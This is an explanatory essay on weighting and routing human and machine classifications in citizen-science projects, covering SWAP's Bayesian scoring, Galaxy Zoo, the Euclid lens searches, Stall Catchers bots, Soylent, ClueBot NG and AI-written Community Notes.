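The Space Warps Analysis Pipeline, or SWAP, uses each volunteer's confusion matrix from the test images to weight their answers on all other images. Every image starts with a probability of containing a lens equal to the expected prevalence of lenses. After each answer, the software updates that probability by Bayes' rule. A "yes" multiplies the odds of a lens by the volunteer's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. A "no" multiplies the odds by the share of lenses the volunteer misses divided by the share of non-lenses they correctly reject.

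Suppose 1% of images contain a lens, and every volunteer says "lens" for 90% of lenses and 10% of non-lenses. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or nine.

| "Yes" answers | Odds of a lens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

If 100 of 10,000 images contain lenses, a volunteer who is right 90% of the time will answer "yes" correctly for 90 of them and wrongly for 990 of the other 9,900. Only about 8% of the "yes" answers are therefore correct, which surprises many people. A "no" would divide the odds of a lens by nine, cancelling one "yes".

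The calculation assumes that the three volunteers erred independently. If all three copied one source, their answers should count as only one, and the probability should have stayed at 8%, but SWAP would still report 88%. Space Warps volunteers could read a discussion forum before they answered, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers' classifications may not have been strictly independent.

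Projects use thresholds to decide when to retire an item, which means they stop showing it. In the first search, each image started with a 0.02% probability of containing a lens. The software retired the image if that probability fell below one in ten million and made it a lens candidate if the probability passed 95%. Volunteers as good as those in the example could have retired an image with four "no" answers or made it a candidate with six "yes" answers. Real volunteers were less reliable, and an image typically needed about ten answers. The system found around 90% of the simulated lenses when it weighted volunteers by skill, but fewer than 80% when it counted them equally.

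The probabilities themselves were far too high. In the first stage, 3,381 images passed the 95% threshold, so more than 3,200 should have contained lenses, but the team expected only about 90 lenses in the entire survey. Some lenses appeared more than once because neighbouring images overlapped, but this cannot explain such a large gap. Part of the reason is that the team had removed anything resembling a lens, including spiral arms and merging galaxies, from the empty test images, so volunteers' false-alarm rates looked lower than they were on confusing images. Different volunteers probably also mistook the same lookalikes for lenses.

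The team had expected many false alarms because the first stage was meant to miss as few lenses as possible. In a second stage, volunteers re-examined the candidates with harder tests, including non-lenses that had fooled people the first time, and narrowed them to 89. SWAP's first-stage probabilities were useful for ranking images and discarding most of them, but a score of 95% did not mean a 95% chance that the image contained a lens.

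### The replay on Galaxy Zoo 2

*Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks* (Beck, Scarlata and colleagues, 2018) tested whether SWAP could have saved effort in an earlier project, Galaxy Zoo 2. That project had collected a median of 44 classifications per galaxy and adjusted for inconsistent volunteers only at the end. Beck and colleagues fed SWAP the stored answers to the project's first question, which asked whether a galaxy was smooth or had features such as a disc, in daily batches. Because the original project had no test images, 15 professional astronomers labelled 3,496 of its galaxies to serve as gold-standard items.

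In 92 days of project time, SWAP retired 226,124 galaxies, 4.7 times as many as the original project, Galaxy Zoo 2, had completed by then. This comparison somewhat favors SWAP, because Galaxy Zoo 2 also needed enough votes to answer its follow-up questions. SWAP's labels matched the original ones 95.7% of the time. When Beck and colleagues instead stopped after the first ten votes on each galaxy, which took about as many votes in total as SWAP, fewer than 90% of the labels matched. With a fixed number of votes per galaxy, they needed 35 to match about as often as SWAP did.

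The system needed fewer votes for two reasons. Easy galaxies left early while difficult ones collected more votes, and weighting votes by skill made each one count for more. With skill weights, the median galaxy needed nine votes, compared with 30 in a simulation that gave every volunteer the same average skill. This reduction came even though half of the volunteers had classified only one or two gold-standard galaxies.

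Beck and colleagues treated the raw majority vote in Galaxy Zoo 2 as the correct label for each galaxy, and SWAP drew its answers from the same votes. The 95.7% therefore measures how well a weighted partial count predicts the full count. If volunteers tended to mistake faint discs for smooth galaxies, the test would have scored SWAP as correct when it repeated the mistake. Some of the mismatches may also not be errors by SWAP, because in 69% of them the original vote was between 40% and 60%.

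Retiring a galaxy after only a few answers can lock in a mistake. With a starting probability of 50% and a threshold of 99%, two "yes" answers from volunteers who are right 95% of the time are enough to retire it. Beck and colleagues found that highly rated volunteers occasionally settled a galaxy wrongly in this way, and they suggest requiring a minimum number of votes. Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues (2019) advise in *Modeling with the Crowd* that an image still near 50% after many answers may be ambiguous. If many images stay near 50%, the project should check whether professionals can classify them consistently, because volunteers may not have understood the question.

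### Volunteers and researchers grade the same lenses

A recent study rated professionals in the same way as volunteers. The European space telescope Euclid is expected to reveal over 100,000 probable lenses, too many for a small team of researchers to inspect repeatedly. In November 2026, Holloway, Verma and colleagues reported in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* on 769 volunteers who made 150,000 classifications of images that researchers had already graded. The volunteers chose between definite, probable, possible and non-lens, rather than just "lens" or "not", so each volunteer had a four-by-four confusion matrix. The project had only 48 training images to start filling in each matrix.

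For clear non-lenses, one researcher's classification was worth only 1.9 volunteers' classifications. This figure does not apply to the other grades. Volunteers needed more classifications to establish that a lens was definite, partly because they often graded definite lenses as probable. Both groups disagreed among themselves about the middling grades. Even groups of up to five researchers could leave the final grade quite uncertain.

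Holloway and colleagues scored both volunteers and researchers against the researchers' own consensus, which gives the researchers an advantage. They removed each researcher's grades from the consensus before scoring that person, but volunteers still had to match the researchers' standards. Telescope measurements planned for about 10,000 lenses should provide an independent test. For now, the study shows that volunteers can often reproduce professional judgement, including any mistakes that professionals share.

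The immediate use is to filter out obvious non-lenses so that researchers don't have to review them. Removing every image with more than a 90% probability of being a non-lens would have eliminated 70% of the non-lenses while losing 1.5% of the definite and probable lenses. Holloway and colleagues also tried using one confusion matrix for the whole crowd, which requires far fewer tests per person. This worked well for non-lenses, but individual matrices made it much faster to identify definite lenses.

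### Rating a machine as one more contributor

A confusion matrix uses only answers and true states, so a project can keep one for a program too. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents Dawid and Skene's model as suitable for experts, crowds and automated processes such as laboratory tests. A program can help if it supplies some information that the other contributors lack, even if it isn't good enough to replace people. Its matrix limits how much weight its answers receive.

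Stall Catchers put this into practice. *Exploring CrowdBots* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2022) reports that the game combines about seven volunteers' answers per vessel, and that the combined answers correctly identify more than 99% of stalled vessels and more than 95% of flowing ones. Only about 2% of the vessels are stalled, so there are still many false alarms. At exactly 99% and 95%, about seven in ten of the vessels marked as stalled would be flowing.

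The organisers ran a contest to automate the task. It drew more than 900 participants and produced 55 distinct models, none of which met the required standard. But the models' hit rates and biases towards one answer or the other were distributed much like those of individual volunteers, so the team entered some of the models as players, called CrowdBots. The first, GAIA, came fourth in a 24-hour event in April 2021. In a longer study, GAIA and two other bots each worked through an entire dataset alongside people. The mixed groups reproduced the answers from an earlier, human-only analysis at least as well as new groups of people did.

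This is encouraging, but the models had learned from Stall Catchers volunteers' answers, so we would expect them to agree with other volunteers. A comparison with experts is more informative, and *AI Readiness Supplement* (Michelucci, 2022), a set of slides for the US National Institutes of Health, reports that mixed groups were also the best predictor of expert data. Experts had made mistakes in this task before, so that result does not show how often the mixed groups were right.

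Two assumptions that work fairly well for people fail for machines. The first is that a contributor's record remains a guide to their next answer. Volunteers' skill usually changes slowly. In the first Space Warps search, average skill rose by about 10% over the first 40 days and fell by a similar amount over the last 40. A model update can suddenly make the whole record obsolete. The Euclid search used the program Zoobot to rank images, and the original version's top 1,000 contained 190 definite or probable lenses. After Zoobot was retrained on lenses from that search, the estimated number was 290. Using the original version's confusion matrix would give the retrained version too little weight, and the same practice would give too much weight to a model that an update had made worse.

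A project therefore has to start a new record for each version of a program. Testing each version is easy because a program can answer thousands of gold-standard items at once, whereas a volunteer, who can get bored, might see 29. But the items have to stay out of the program's training data, or the score will measure memorization.

The second assumption is that each additional answer provides new evidence. A program with fixed settings repeats any error each time it processes the same image. If the volunteers in the worked example were three copies of one program, the probability would have to stay at 8%, however accurate the program's confusion matrix was. Language models can give different answers from run to run, but they often repeat a wrong one.

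A machine's weakness also affects more of the data than a person's. A volunteer who cannot recognise faint stalls affects only the vessels they see, but each of the three bots classified every vessel. If the bots shared that weakness and a project collected seven answers per vessel, they could give three of the seven answers, all wrong, on every faint stall in the dataset. To detect this, the project would have to break the bots' confusion matrices down by type of vessel and count how often the bots were wrong together, because three separate matrices would not show it.

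OECD OPSI's account of CrowdBots lists continuous learning during the game as a possible next step. Each round of training would make the bots' track records out of date. If the bots learned from answers they had helped to produce, they could also reinforce their own mistakes, as iNaturalist's species suggestions can.

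## Deciding what people see and what machines settle

In Stall Catchers, people and bots classified the same blood vessels, but telescopes take far too many pictures for people to look at them all. In 2018 Beck and colleagues estimated that Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, at their pace at the time, would need more than sixty years to classify even 0.1% of the galaxies that upcoming surveys would photograph. A project this large needs a routing rule to determine which pictures people see and which a machine classifies alone. Astronomers have tried several such rules and measured the losses from some of them.

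### Purity and completeness

A filter's purity is the share of the items it selects that have the property being sought. Its completeness is the share of all the items with that property that it selects. For example, if a filter searches 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a lens, and selects 200 images, 80 of which contain a lens, its purity is 80/200, or 40%, and its completeness is 80/100, or 80%.

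Loosening the threshold usually raises completeness and lowers purity. False alarms take up the next checker's time, while a missed lens may never be checked again. The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the search. Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* that a program that is right about 99.9% of galaxies produces roughly 1,000 false alarms in a million galaxies, which researchers can easily check. The same program produces 100,000 false alarms in 100 million galaxies.

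### Handing over what the model is sure of

Beck and colleagues followed their replay of Galaxy Zoo 2 with a second experiment, Galaxy Zoo Express, in which a program took over galaxies once it was good enough. They again fed the volunteers' stored answers through SWAP, the software that weights each answer by the volunteer's record. Each simulated night, the system went through four steps:

1. SWAP processed the day's answers and retired the galaxies that volunteers had settled.
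2. A random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, trained on those galaxies. It worked from measurements of each galaxy, such as how concentrated and how lopsided its light was.
3. The system tested the forest on settled galaxies that it had held back from training.
4. Once the forest was accurate enough, it classified every galaxy still in the system. The system retired those the forest was sure about and kept the rest for volunteers or for a later attempt by the forest.

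In 32 days of project time, volunteers and the machine together retired 210,803 galaxies, and 93.1% of the labels matched the original Galaxy Zoo 2 votes. With SWAP alone, 95.7% matched, but volunteers retired only about 2,500 galaxies a day. Adding the forest raised the rate to about 6,600 a day, with 26 more mismatches per 1,000 galaxies. An astronomer studying the average properties of a large population might accept the extra mismatches, but one looking for a rare type of galaxy might not.

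Some of the extra mismatches may be the volunteers' mistakes, since Beck and colleagues found evidence that the forest could correctly identify some galaxies that people got wrong.

The nightly test probably overstated the forest's accuracy. SWAP finishes with easy galaxies first, so the forest was trained and tested on galaxies that were easier, on average, than those still to be classified. The volunteers' results were also better early on. After 20 days of SWAP alone, 92% of the galaxies it had labelled as having features such as a disc matched the original label. By day 92 this purity had fallen to 86.7%, partly because the harder galaxies retired later.

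Once the forest had retired a galaxy, volunteers stopped seeing it, so they could not catch the forest's confident mistakes.

### Asking people where the model will learn most

*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) describes a different rule, used on 314,000 galaxies photographed from Chile. Collecting the usual 40 answers for each galaxy would have taken about eight years. From June 2019, the project instead asked for 40 answers on the galaxies that would be most useful for training its model and at least five on each of the others. This way of choosing training examples is called active learning.

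The researchers had a neural network predict the volunteers' answers many times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. To find the most informative galaxies, they looked for those on which these versions were individually confident but disagreed with one another.

A simplified case with one volunteer shows how the score works. Suppose the average prediction for two galaxies is a 50% chance that the volunteer will answer "featured". For galaxy A, every version of the network predicts 50%. For galaxy B, half of them predict 95% and half predict 5%. Uncertainty can be measured in bits: a 50:50 question has 1 bit and a 95:5 question has 0.29. The score is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions:

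- galaxy A: 1 − 1 = 0
- galaxy B: 1 − 0.29 = 0.71

Galaxy A is probably ambiguous, so 40 answers would mostly confirm that people disagree about it. Galaxy B is worth asking about because the versions of the model cannot all be right, and the volunteers' answers will show which to trust. A rule that sent people the model's least confident predictions would treat the two galaxies alike.

The finished model predicted the volunteers' answers about as accurately as asking 5 to 15 volunteers would have, depending on the question. It was about 99% accurate on every question, but only for galaxies on which the volunteers largely agreed. Both figures measure how well the model predicts volunteers' answers, including any mistakes they share.

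Active learning also has a weakness. If every version of the network is confidently wrong about a galaxy in the same way, that galaxy scores close to zero and gets only about five answers. Those five can still reveal the error. If the model gives each volunteer a 95% chance of answering "smooth" and all five answer "featured", the model is almost certainly wrong. Galaxy Zoo Express had no such check on the galaxies its forest retired.

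More recent projects start from a model already trained on galaxies. Zoobot, which the Euclid search also uses, was first trained on about 92 million Galaxy Zoo classifications. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pretrained model needs around a thousand examples to learn a new task, whereas one trained from scratch typically needs tens of thousands. In *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025), Zoobot and tens of thousands of volunteers classified more than 41,000 galaxies. The project used active learning to improve both the model and the volunteers' experience. It also found 51 new gravitational lenses, although its main task was to describe the shapes of galaxies.

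### The Euclid search as a chain

The search for lenses in images from the Euclid telescope runs in stages, each of which discards most of the images it receives and passes the rest to a slower, more careful stage. In the 2025 release, which covered a small patch of sky, eight neural networks from five teams scored about a million galaxies. Around 1,800 volunteers then looked at roughly 115,000 of the images in six weeks. The networks had given high scores to about 65% of these, and the team had picked the rest at random. Finally, 61 researchers graded some 7,400 images and found 250 definite lenses and 247 probable ones.

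Researchers then used software to model the candidates as physical lenses. The software produced a good fit for 374 of them, but the fits led the researchers to conclude that 59 were probably not lenses. Only seven of those 59 had the top grade.

Using several networks helped because each missed lenses that others found. Even the best network, Zoobot, had only 406 of the 497 lenses among its 20,000 highest-ranked images. In *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E* (2025), Holloway, Verma and colleagues combined the networks' scores with the volunteers' answers, after adjusting for how reliable each source was. This ensemble reached 52% purity at 50% completeness, which means that a list of about 480 images would contain half of the known lenses. Finding as many by choosing images at random would require looking through about half a million. The researchers' grades served as the correct answers,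 so a lens that never reached a researcher did not count as missed.

The 2026 release covered about 30 times as much sky. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks scored 68 million images and sent 220,000 to volunteers, who also saw 50,000 random ones. About 30,000 images reached the researchers, who found 6,073 definite and 8,999 probable lenses, more high-confidence candidates than in all previous catalogues combined.

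*Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team set the cutoffs. A score of 0.9 can mean different things from different networks, so the team first ran a trial on a small area. Volunteers looked at about 60,000 images from it, half of them random, and researchers graded the most promising 3,100. This showed the purity at each rank, meaning the share of images that were really lenses. In the main search, an image went to volunteers if any network, or an ensemble of the best two, placed it above the rank where purity fell to 8%. Accepting images that only one network ranked highly preserved unusual lenses that the others ranked low.

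Images above a much stricter cutoff, set at 80% purity, also went straight to the researchers. Human screening would have added little for these. Two of the best networks had no non-lenses among their 1,000 highest-ranked images, according to the researchers' grades. The other images went through one or two rounds with volunteers, who first answered "lens" or "not" and then graded the promising ones.

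### What the first filter drops

Volunteers and researchers could overrule a network that had mistaken a spiral galaxy for a lens, but if it had rejected a real lens, they never saw the picture. Later stages can therefore raise the purity of the final list but can't recover what earlier stages lost. Losses also compound, so if three stages each keep 80% of the lenses they receive, only 51% remain. The direct route from the networks to the researchers partly solves this problem because the clearest lenses need to pass only one cutoff.

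The stages also all tend to miss faint lenses. The 2026 team inserted simulated lenses at the volunteer stage and tracked them through to the researchers' grades. Brightness had the most effect on whether a lens passed each stage, and typically fewer than 20% of the faintest simulated lenses passed them all. If people and networks all struggle with faint arcs, adding another reviewer will recover few of them.

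The search loses some lenses before any network processes an image. In 2025, the team considered only galaxies above a certain brightness, which removed about 90% of the galaxies and, by its own estimate, about 25% of the lenses. It also excluded every object in the catalogue from Gaia, a satellite that maps stars. This was a convenient way to remove stars, but it also removed some bright, nearby galaxies. The team found this problem by comparing its results with a separate search for nearby lenses. For 2026, it dropped the Gaia rule and included fainter galaxies.

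### Checking a random sample of the rejects

A project can estimate what its filter has lost by having people look at a random sample of the rejected items. Suppose a filter passes 600 lenses and rejects a million images. People check 10,000 of the rejects and find four lenses:

- share of rejects that are lenses: 4/10,000 = 0.04%
- estimated lenses lost: 0.04% × 1,000,000 = 400
- estimated completeness: 600/(600 + 400) = 60%

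Four is a small number, and chance could easily have made it two or seven. The 95% range for the loss runs from about 110 to 1,020 lenses, which puts completeness between 37% and 85%. The people checking the sample also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the lenses they see, the best estimate of the loss doubles to 800 and completeness falls to 43%.

The 2025 Euclid team, Walmsley and colleagues, estimated what share of the lenses their search had found by using 40,000 random images from the whole search, including some that the networks had ranked highly. The images contained 31 definite or probable lenses. At that rate, the million or so galaxies would contain about 840, and the search had found about 500, or around 60%. The networks had picked out 21 of the 31 lenses for inspection, which implied a second estimate of 66%. By either estimate, the networks had discarded about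 a third of the lenses or more. Neither estimate includes lenses that the volunteers failed to recognise.

In 2026, the team added a check on the volunteers. Researchers graded about 1,000 random images from the first volunteer round and about 2,000 from the second, regardless of how the volunteers had answered. The team used these samples and the 50,000 random images from the whole search to estimate the losses at each stage. The figures below leave out areas that the team searched separately, and the ranges should contain the true number about 95% of the time.

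| Stage | Images rejected | Definite lenses found | Definite lenses lost | Definite and probable lenses found | Definite and probable lenses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 60 million | 4,000 | 490 (0 to 5,800) | 6,300 | 5,300 (400 to 21,700) |
| Volunteers, first round | 110,000 | 470 | 270 (30 to 1,800) | 1,600 | 7,100 (3,900 to 11,700) |
| Volunteers, second round | 23,000 | 510 | 860 (630 to 1,200) | 2,700 | 7,000 (6,400 to 7,800) |

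Completeness in this part of the search was about 73% for definite lenses but only 34% for definite and probable lenses together. The candidates that the networks sent directly to the researchers had a purity of 74%. With those candidates alone, completeness for definite and probable lenses would have been 21%, so the volunteers added a good deal.

The estimates for the networks are very uncertain. Of the 50,000 random images, 49,876 were ones the networks had rejected, and nobody found a definite lens among them. But each of these images represents about 1,200 rejects, so even if the networks had rejected 3,600 definite lenses that volunteers would recognise, a sample this size would contain none about 5% of the time. Lines and colleagues say that the most likely number of definite lenses the networks lost is zero, and that the estimate of 490 comes from their statistical assumptions.

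The figure of 5,300 definite and probable lenses depends almost entirely on one image. The sample of images the network rejected contained a single probable lens, which represents about 1,200 others. The team estimated that volunteers pass on only about a quarter of the definite and probable lenses they see, which raises the estimate to roughly 5,000.

In 2025, each random image represented only 27 galaxies. The 2026 sample was slightly larger, but the search had grown more than sixtyfold. The networks had also improved. The 2026 random sample contained five definite lenses, and the networks had sent all five directly to the researchers. As a filter improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so measuring its error rate takes a larger sample.

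The samples from the volunteer rounds were more informative. The team sampled high-scoring rejects more heavily, because they were more likely to be lenses, and corrected for this in the calculation. In the higher-scoring group from the second round, 369 of 781 rejected images were definite or probable lenses. The team had set the cutoff by how many images the researchers had time to grade, so many good candidates fell below it even though the volunteers may have judged them correctly. Better networks or more skilful volunteers would not have solved that problem.

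The 2026 team used lenses reported by earlier surveys to check what the brightness cuts had removed, since a random sample taken after the cuts could not show this. After rechecking those lenses in Euclid's sharper images, researchers had 549 to test the search against. The catalogue stage had lost only eight, mostly because of flaws in the images. The search recovered 290 of the 303 sure lenses, or 96%, and 138 of the 246 possible ones. Of the 13 sure lenses it missed, the networks had rejected four, the volunteers had rejected eight, and one was missing from the Euclid catalogue. The 96% is probably too high for lenses in general because most of the known ones had been found from the ground and were therefore large and bright.

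Random images can also help researchers check for bias when a model trains on its own discoveries. The 2026 networks learned partly from lenses that earlier versions had found, so they could keep improving at finding familiar types while still missing others. Holloway and colleagues included simulated lenses in the training data to reduce this risk, and they could use the random images to look for the bias. Audits may become even more important, because Lines and colleagues expect that later releases will probably have to automate the final grading too.

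### Finding things the model has no label for

All of these audits look for a known type of object. Gravity Spy, a Zooniverse project launched in 2016, shows how people can find new types. The LIGO detectors, which record gravitational waves, also pick up many short bursts of noise called glitches. *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how volunteers and a neural network sort pictures of these glitches by shape to help scientists trace their causes. The network can choose only from the labels it was trained on, but volunteers can answer "none of the above", collect similar examples and propose a new class. During early testing they identified two new classes, Paired Doves and Helix. Paired Doves was important because it resembles the signal LIGO looks for from two massive objects spiralling together.

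Something similar happened with Euclid images in a Galaxy Zoo project. The volunteers' main job was to describe galaxy shapes, but they could also flag possible lenses, and they flagged 814 among 140,000 images. Researchers graded 56 of these as definite lenses and 19 as probable.

Such finds depend on how the project chooses which cases to show people. The network may confidently label a new kind of glitch as a familiar one if the two look alike. If the project showed people only the cases the network was unsure about, they would not see that glitch.

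Gravity Spy does show people glitches that its network has labelled with high confidence, because it uses them to train newcomers. Newcomers start with these and only a few distinctive classes. As they improve, they unlock more classes and see glitches the network is less sure about. *Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training* (Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on 386 newcomers. Those who progressed gradually were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 54% for those who had to learn all the classes at once. They also classified more images, 228 compared with 121. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the easier start.

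People can also notice the network's confident mistakes in the training images. But beginners see most of these images, and they have the least experience for judging whether the network's label is right.

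## Separating those who propose from those who check

A Gravity Spy beginner who spots a wrong label is checking an answer that a network proposed. Other systems divide the work this way deliberately, with one contributor proposing a change and others deciding whether to keep it. This suits open-ended tasks such as editing. Two people who edit the same paragraph rarely write the same words, so a project cannot count matching answers as reCAPTCHA did, but it can ask other people to vote on each version.

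### Find, fix and verify

Soylent was an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers, who shortened or proofread it. Bernstein, Little and colleagues report in *Soylent* (2010) that roughly 30% of the answers to open-ended tasks like these were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who changed a single character in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, and one reworded a phrase by inserting ten synonyms in a row. Workers also added errors, including an edit that described the novel *Of Mice and Men* as a film.

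Soylent therefore split each edit into three stages:

1. Find: up to ten workers mark passages that need attention. A passage goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it.
2. Fix: three to five workers rewrite the passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that part.
3. Verify: three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one may vote.

A lazy worker would fix the easiest error if given the choice, so separating the first two stages directs effort to the harder ones. Limiting the edit to one passage restrains overeager workers. It also lets the software identify which rewrites address the same problem, so that people can compare them.

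The team tested the proofreader on five short texts containing 49 errors. Workers found 33 of them and fixed 29. The other 16 were missed at the first stage because too few workers marked them. The four errors that workers found but did not fix each shared a passage with another error, and workers corrected only the more noticeable one. Voting worked well. Although 28 of the 62 different corrections that workers suggested were ungrammatical, the winning suggestions fixed 88% of the errors found.

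Voting did much less for the shortening tool. Workers produced 126 shortened passages, 37 of them ungrammatical. Voters rejected 19 of those, along with 15 good ones. This reduced the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20%. Voters made 33 wrong decisions in all, compared with 37 if they had accepted every version.

Voters had different tasks in the two tools, which may explain the difference. Proofreading voters chose the best of several suggestions, so they only had to recognise one good one. Shortening voters had to judge every version, and each was instructed to name at least one with serious language problems, even if there were none. Unlike the proofreading voters, a reviewer who must approve or reject a single piece of work from an AI agent has no alternatives to compare it with.

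Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37 ungrammatical versions, fewer than the voters did, but together they caught 24. This is close to the roughly 25 they would have caught if they had missed errors independently, so Word was a useful second checker.

No stage examined the finished paragraph. In one technical text, two workers shortened different parts of the same sentence in ways that did not match. Each could see the original paragraph but not the other's cuts.

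### Correcting a map of a fly's brain

In FlyWire, software makes the first proposal and people correct it. The software traced each neuron through electron microscope images of thin slices of an adult fly's brain. Its errors were false splits, which cut one neuron into pieces, and false merges, which joined parts of different neurons.

The corrections took a lot of work. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* used an early set of 27,706 FlyWire neurons, and its acknowledgements credit 100 people with 1,366,543 edits to them, about 49 per neuron. The later release described in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* contains 139,255 neurons.

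The order of the work also matters. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, fly research groups did much of the early proofreading and concentrated on the neurons they were studying. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest, with help from citizen scientists. People who need a result have a good reason to check it, but somebody has to take responsibility for the gaps they leave where nobody needs a result yet.

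A separate project mapped the central nervous system of a male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent an estimated 44 person-years on it over three years. The best automated tracing available to the team still left many errors for people to find. The proofreaders first attached stray cell bodies to their main fibres and then separated the major false merges.

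Anatomy makes some of these errors easy to see. A neuron has only one cell body, so a traced piece with two must contain a false merge. A missing twig is harder to notice because the rest still looks like a neuron. There is no known correct map of a fly's brain to check against, so a project can estimate how common such errors are only by having someone proofread a sample again.

### ClueBot NG and its outages

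Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately, so checkers usually review changes that readers can already see. ClueBot NG, a program on the English-language edition, undoes edits that look like vandalism without prior human approval. To limit the harm, its operators first decide how many false alarms they will accept.

The program scores every edit by how much it resembles vandalism and reverts those that score above a threshold. The operators set a limit on the share of good edits it may revert. They then run it on edits that people have already classified and choose a threshold that keeps it within that limit. If the test set has 10,000 good edits and the limit is 0.1%, the threshold is the score that only ten of them exceed. The program leaves every edit below the threshold alone, including a good deal of vandalism.

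The limit is on the share of good edits that the program reverts, so the share of reverts that are mistakes can be much higher. Suppose 5% of 100,000 edits are vandalism and the program catches 40% of it. It would correctly revert 2,000 edits and wrongly revert 95 of the 95,000 good ones, so about one revert in 22 would be a mistake. A stricter limit would spare more good edits, including those by newcomers, who may leave after a wrong revert. It would also leave more vandalism for people to catch.

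ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*. Wikipedia took almost twice as long to revert edits without the program. Other editors and tools at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but eventually caught up.

The backup worked because the layers overlapped. ClueBot NG's threshold always left some vandalism for others to catch, so they were already patrolling when the bot failed. A damaged page also stays in view until somebody repairs it. Galaxy Zoo Express had no such overlap, because volunteers stopped seeing a galaxy once the program retired it.

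The delay still did harm, because if readers visit a page at a steady rate, doubling the time to a revert doubles the number who see the damage. The outages were also too short to show whether people could keep up for years without the program, or whether they would still be good at the work after leaving most of it to software for a decade. And because the study counted reverts, it would have missed any plausible falsehood that nobody noticed.

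### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets X users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings meet a set standard.

An early version required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". A large group with a shared viewpoint can meet that standard without convincing anyone else. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a model that predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

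predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters call notes helpful overall.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's quality, meaning whatever helpfulness the other terms leave unexplained.
- fᵤ × fₙ is the agreement between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

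The software estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on raters' politics, but the viewpoint scale it finds closely matches the left-right political spectrum.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, and 80 of them have a viewpoint of +1 while 20 have a viewpoint of −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the mean and leniency terms add up to 0.5 for everyone. Both notes get 80 "helpful" ratings:

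- Everyone in the larger group likes the first note and everyone in the smaller group dislikes it. Its quality plus its viewpoint must equal 0.5, and its quality minus its viewpoint must equal −0.5. The quality is therefore 0 and the viewpoint is 0.5.
- Four-fifths of each group like the second note. Its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.3.

The model attributes all of the first note's support to shared politics, so the note gets no credit for quality. A note gets that credit only for support across viewpoints, which shared politics can't explain.

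The model also pulls a note's quality score towards zero when the note has few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives a simplified formula in which the effect is the same as adding some imaginary ratings of zero. With five imaginary ratings, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.4 would score 0.2 after five real ratings and 0.36 after fifty.

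Goyal and colleagues criticise the model for giving all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality after adjusting for their viewpoints. This slows agreement and helps careless or organised raters distort the result. Their alternative gives more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings follow the emerging consensus, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. On widely rated notes from before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to come equally close to the estimate from a full set of ratings. They used that estimate as the benchmark because no outside measure of a note's quality exists.

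Agreement across viewpoints is useful evidence, and one review of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. But requiring agreement also blocks sound notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count in a Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none passed.

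### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. AI writers receive posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading, and raters see a label on every AI-written note.

The share of notes written by AI accounts grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, at an early stage, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator reported that eight such accounts were writing 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator attributed the accounts to hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta reports that X itself runs the six dominant ones.

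X's main system is the Community Writer. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, its developers, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), measured its share of the whole programme over four weeks in June 2026.

| | Community Writer | All other writers, human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% | 59% |
| Notes rated helpful and shown | 52% | 48% |
| Views of those notes | 55% | 45% |
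| Ratings used | 22% | 78% |

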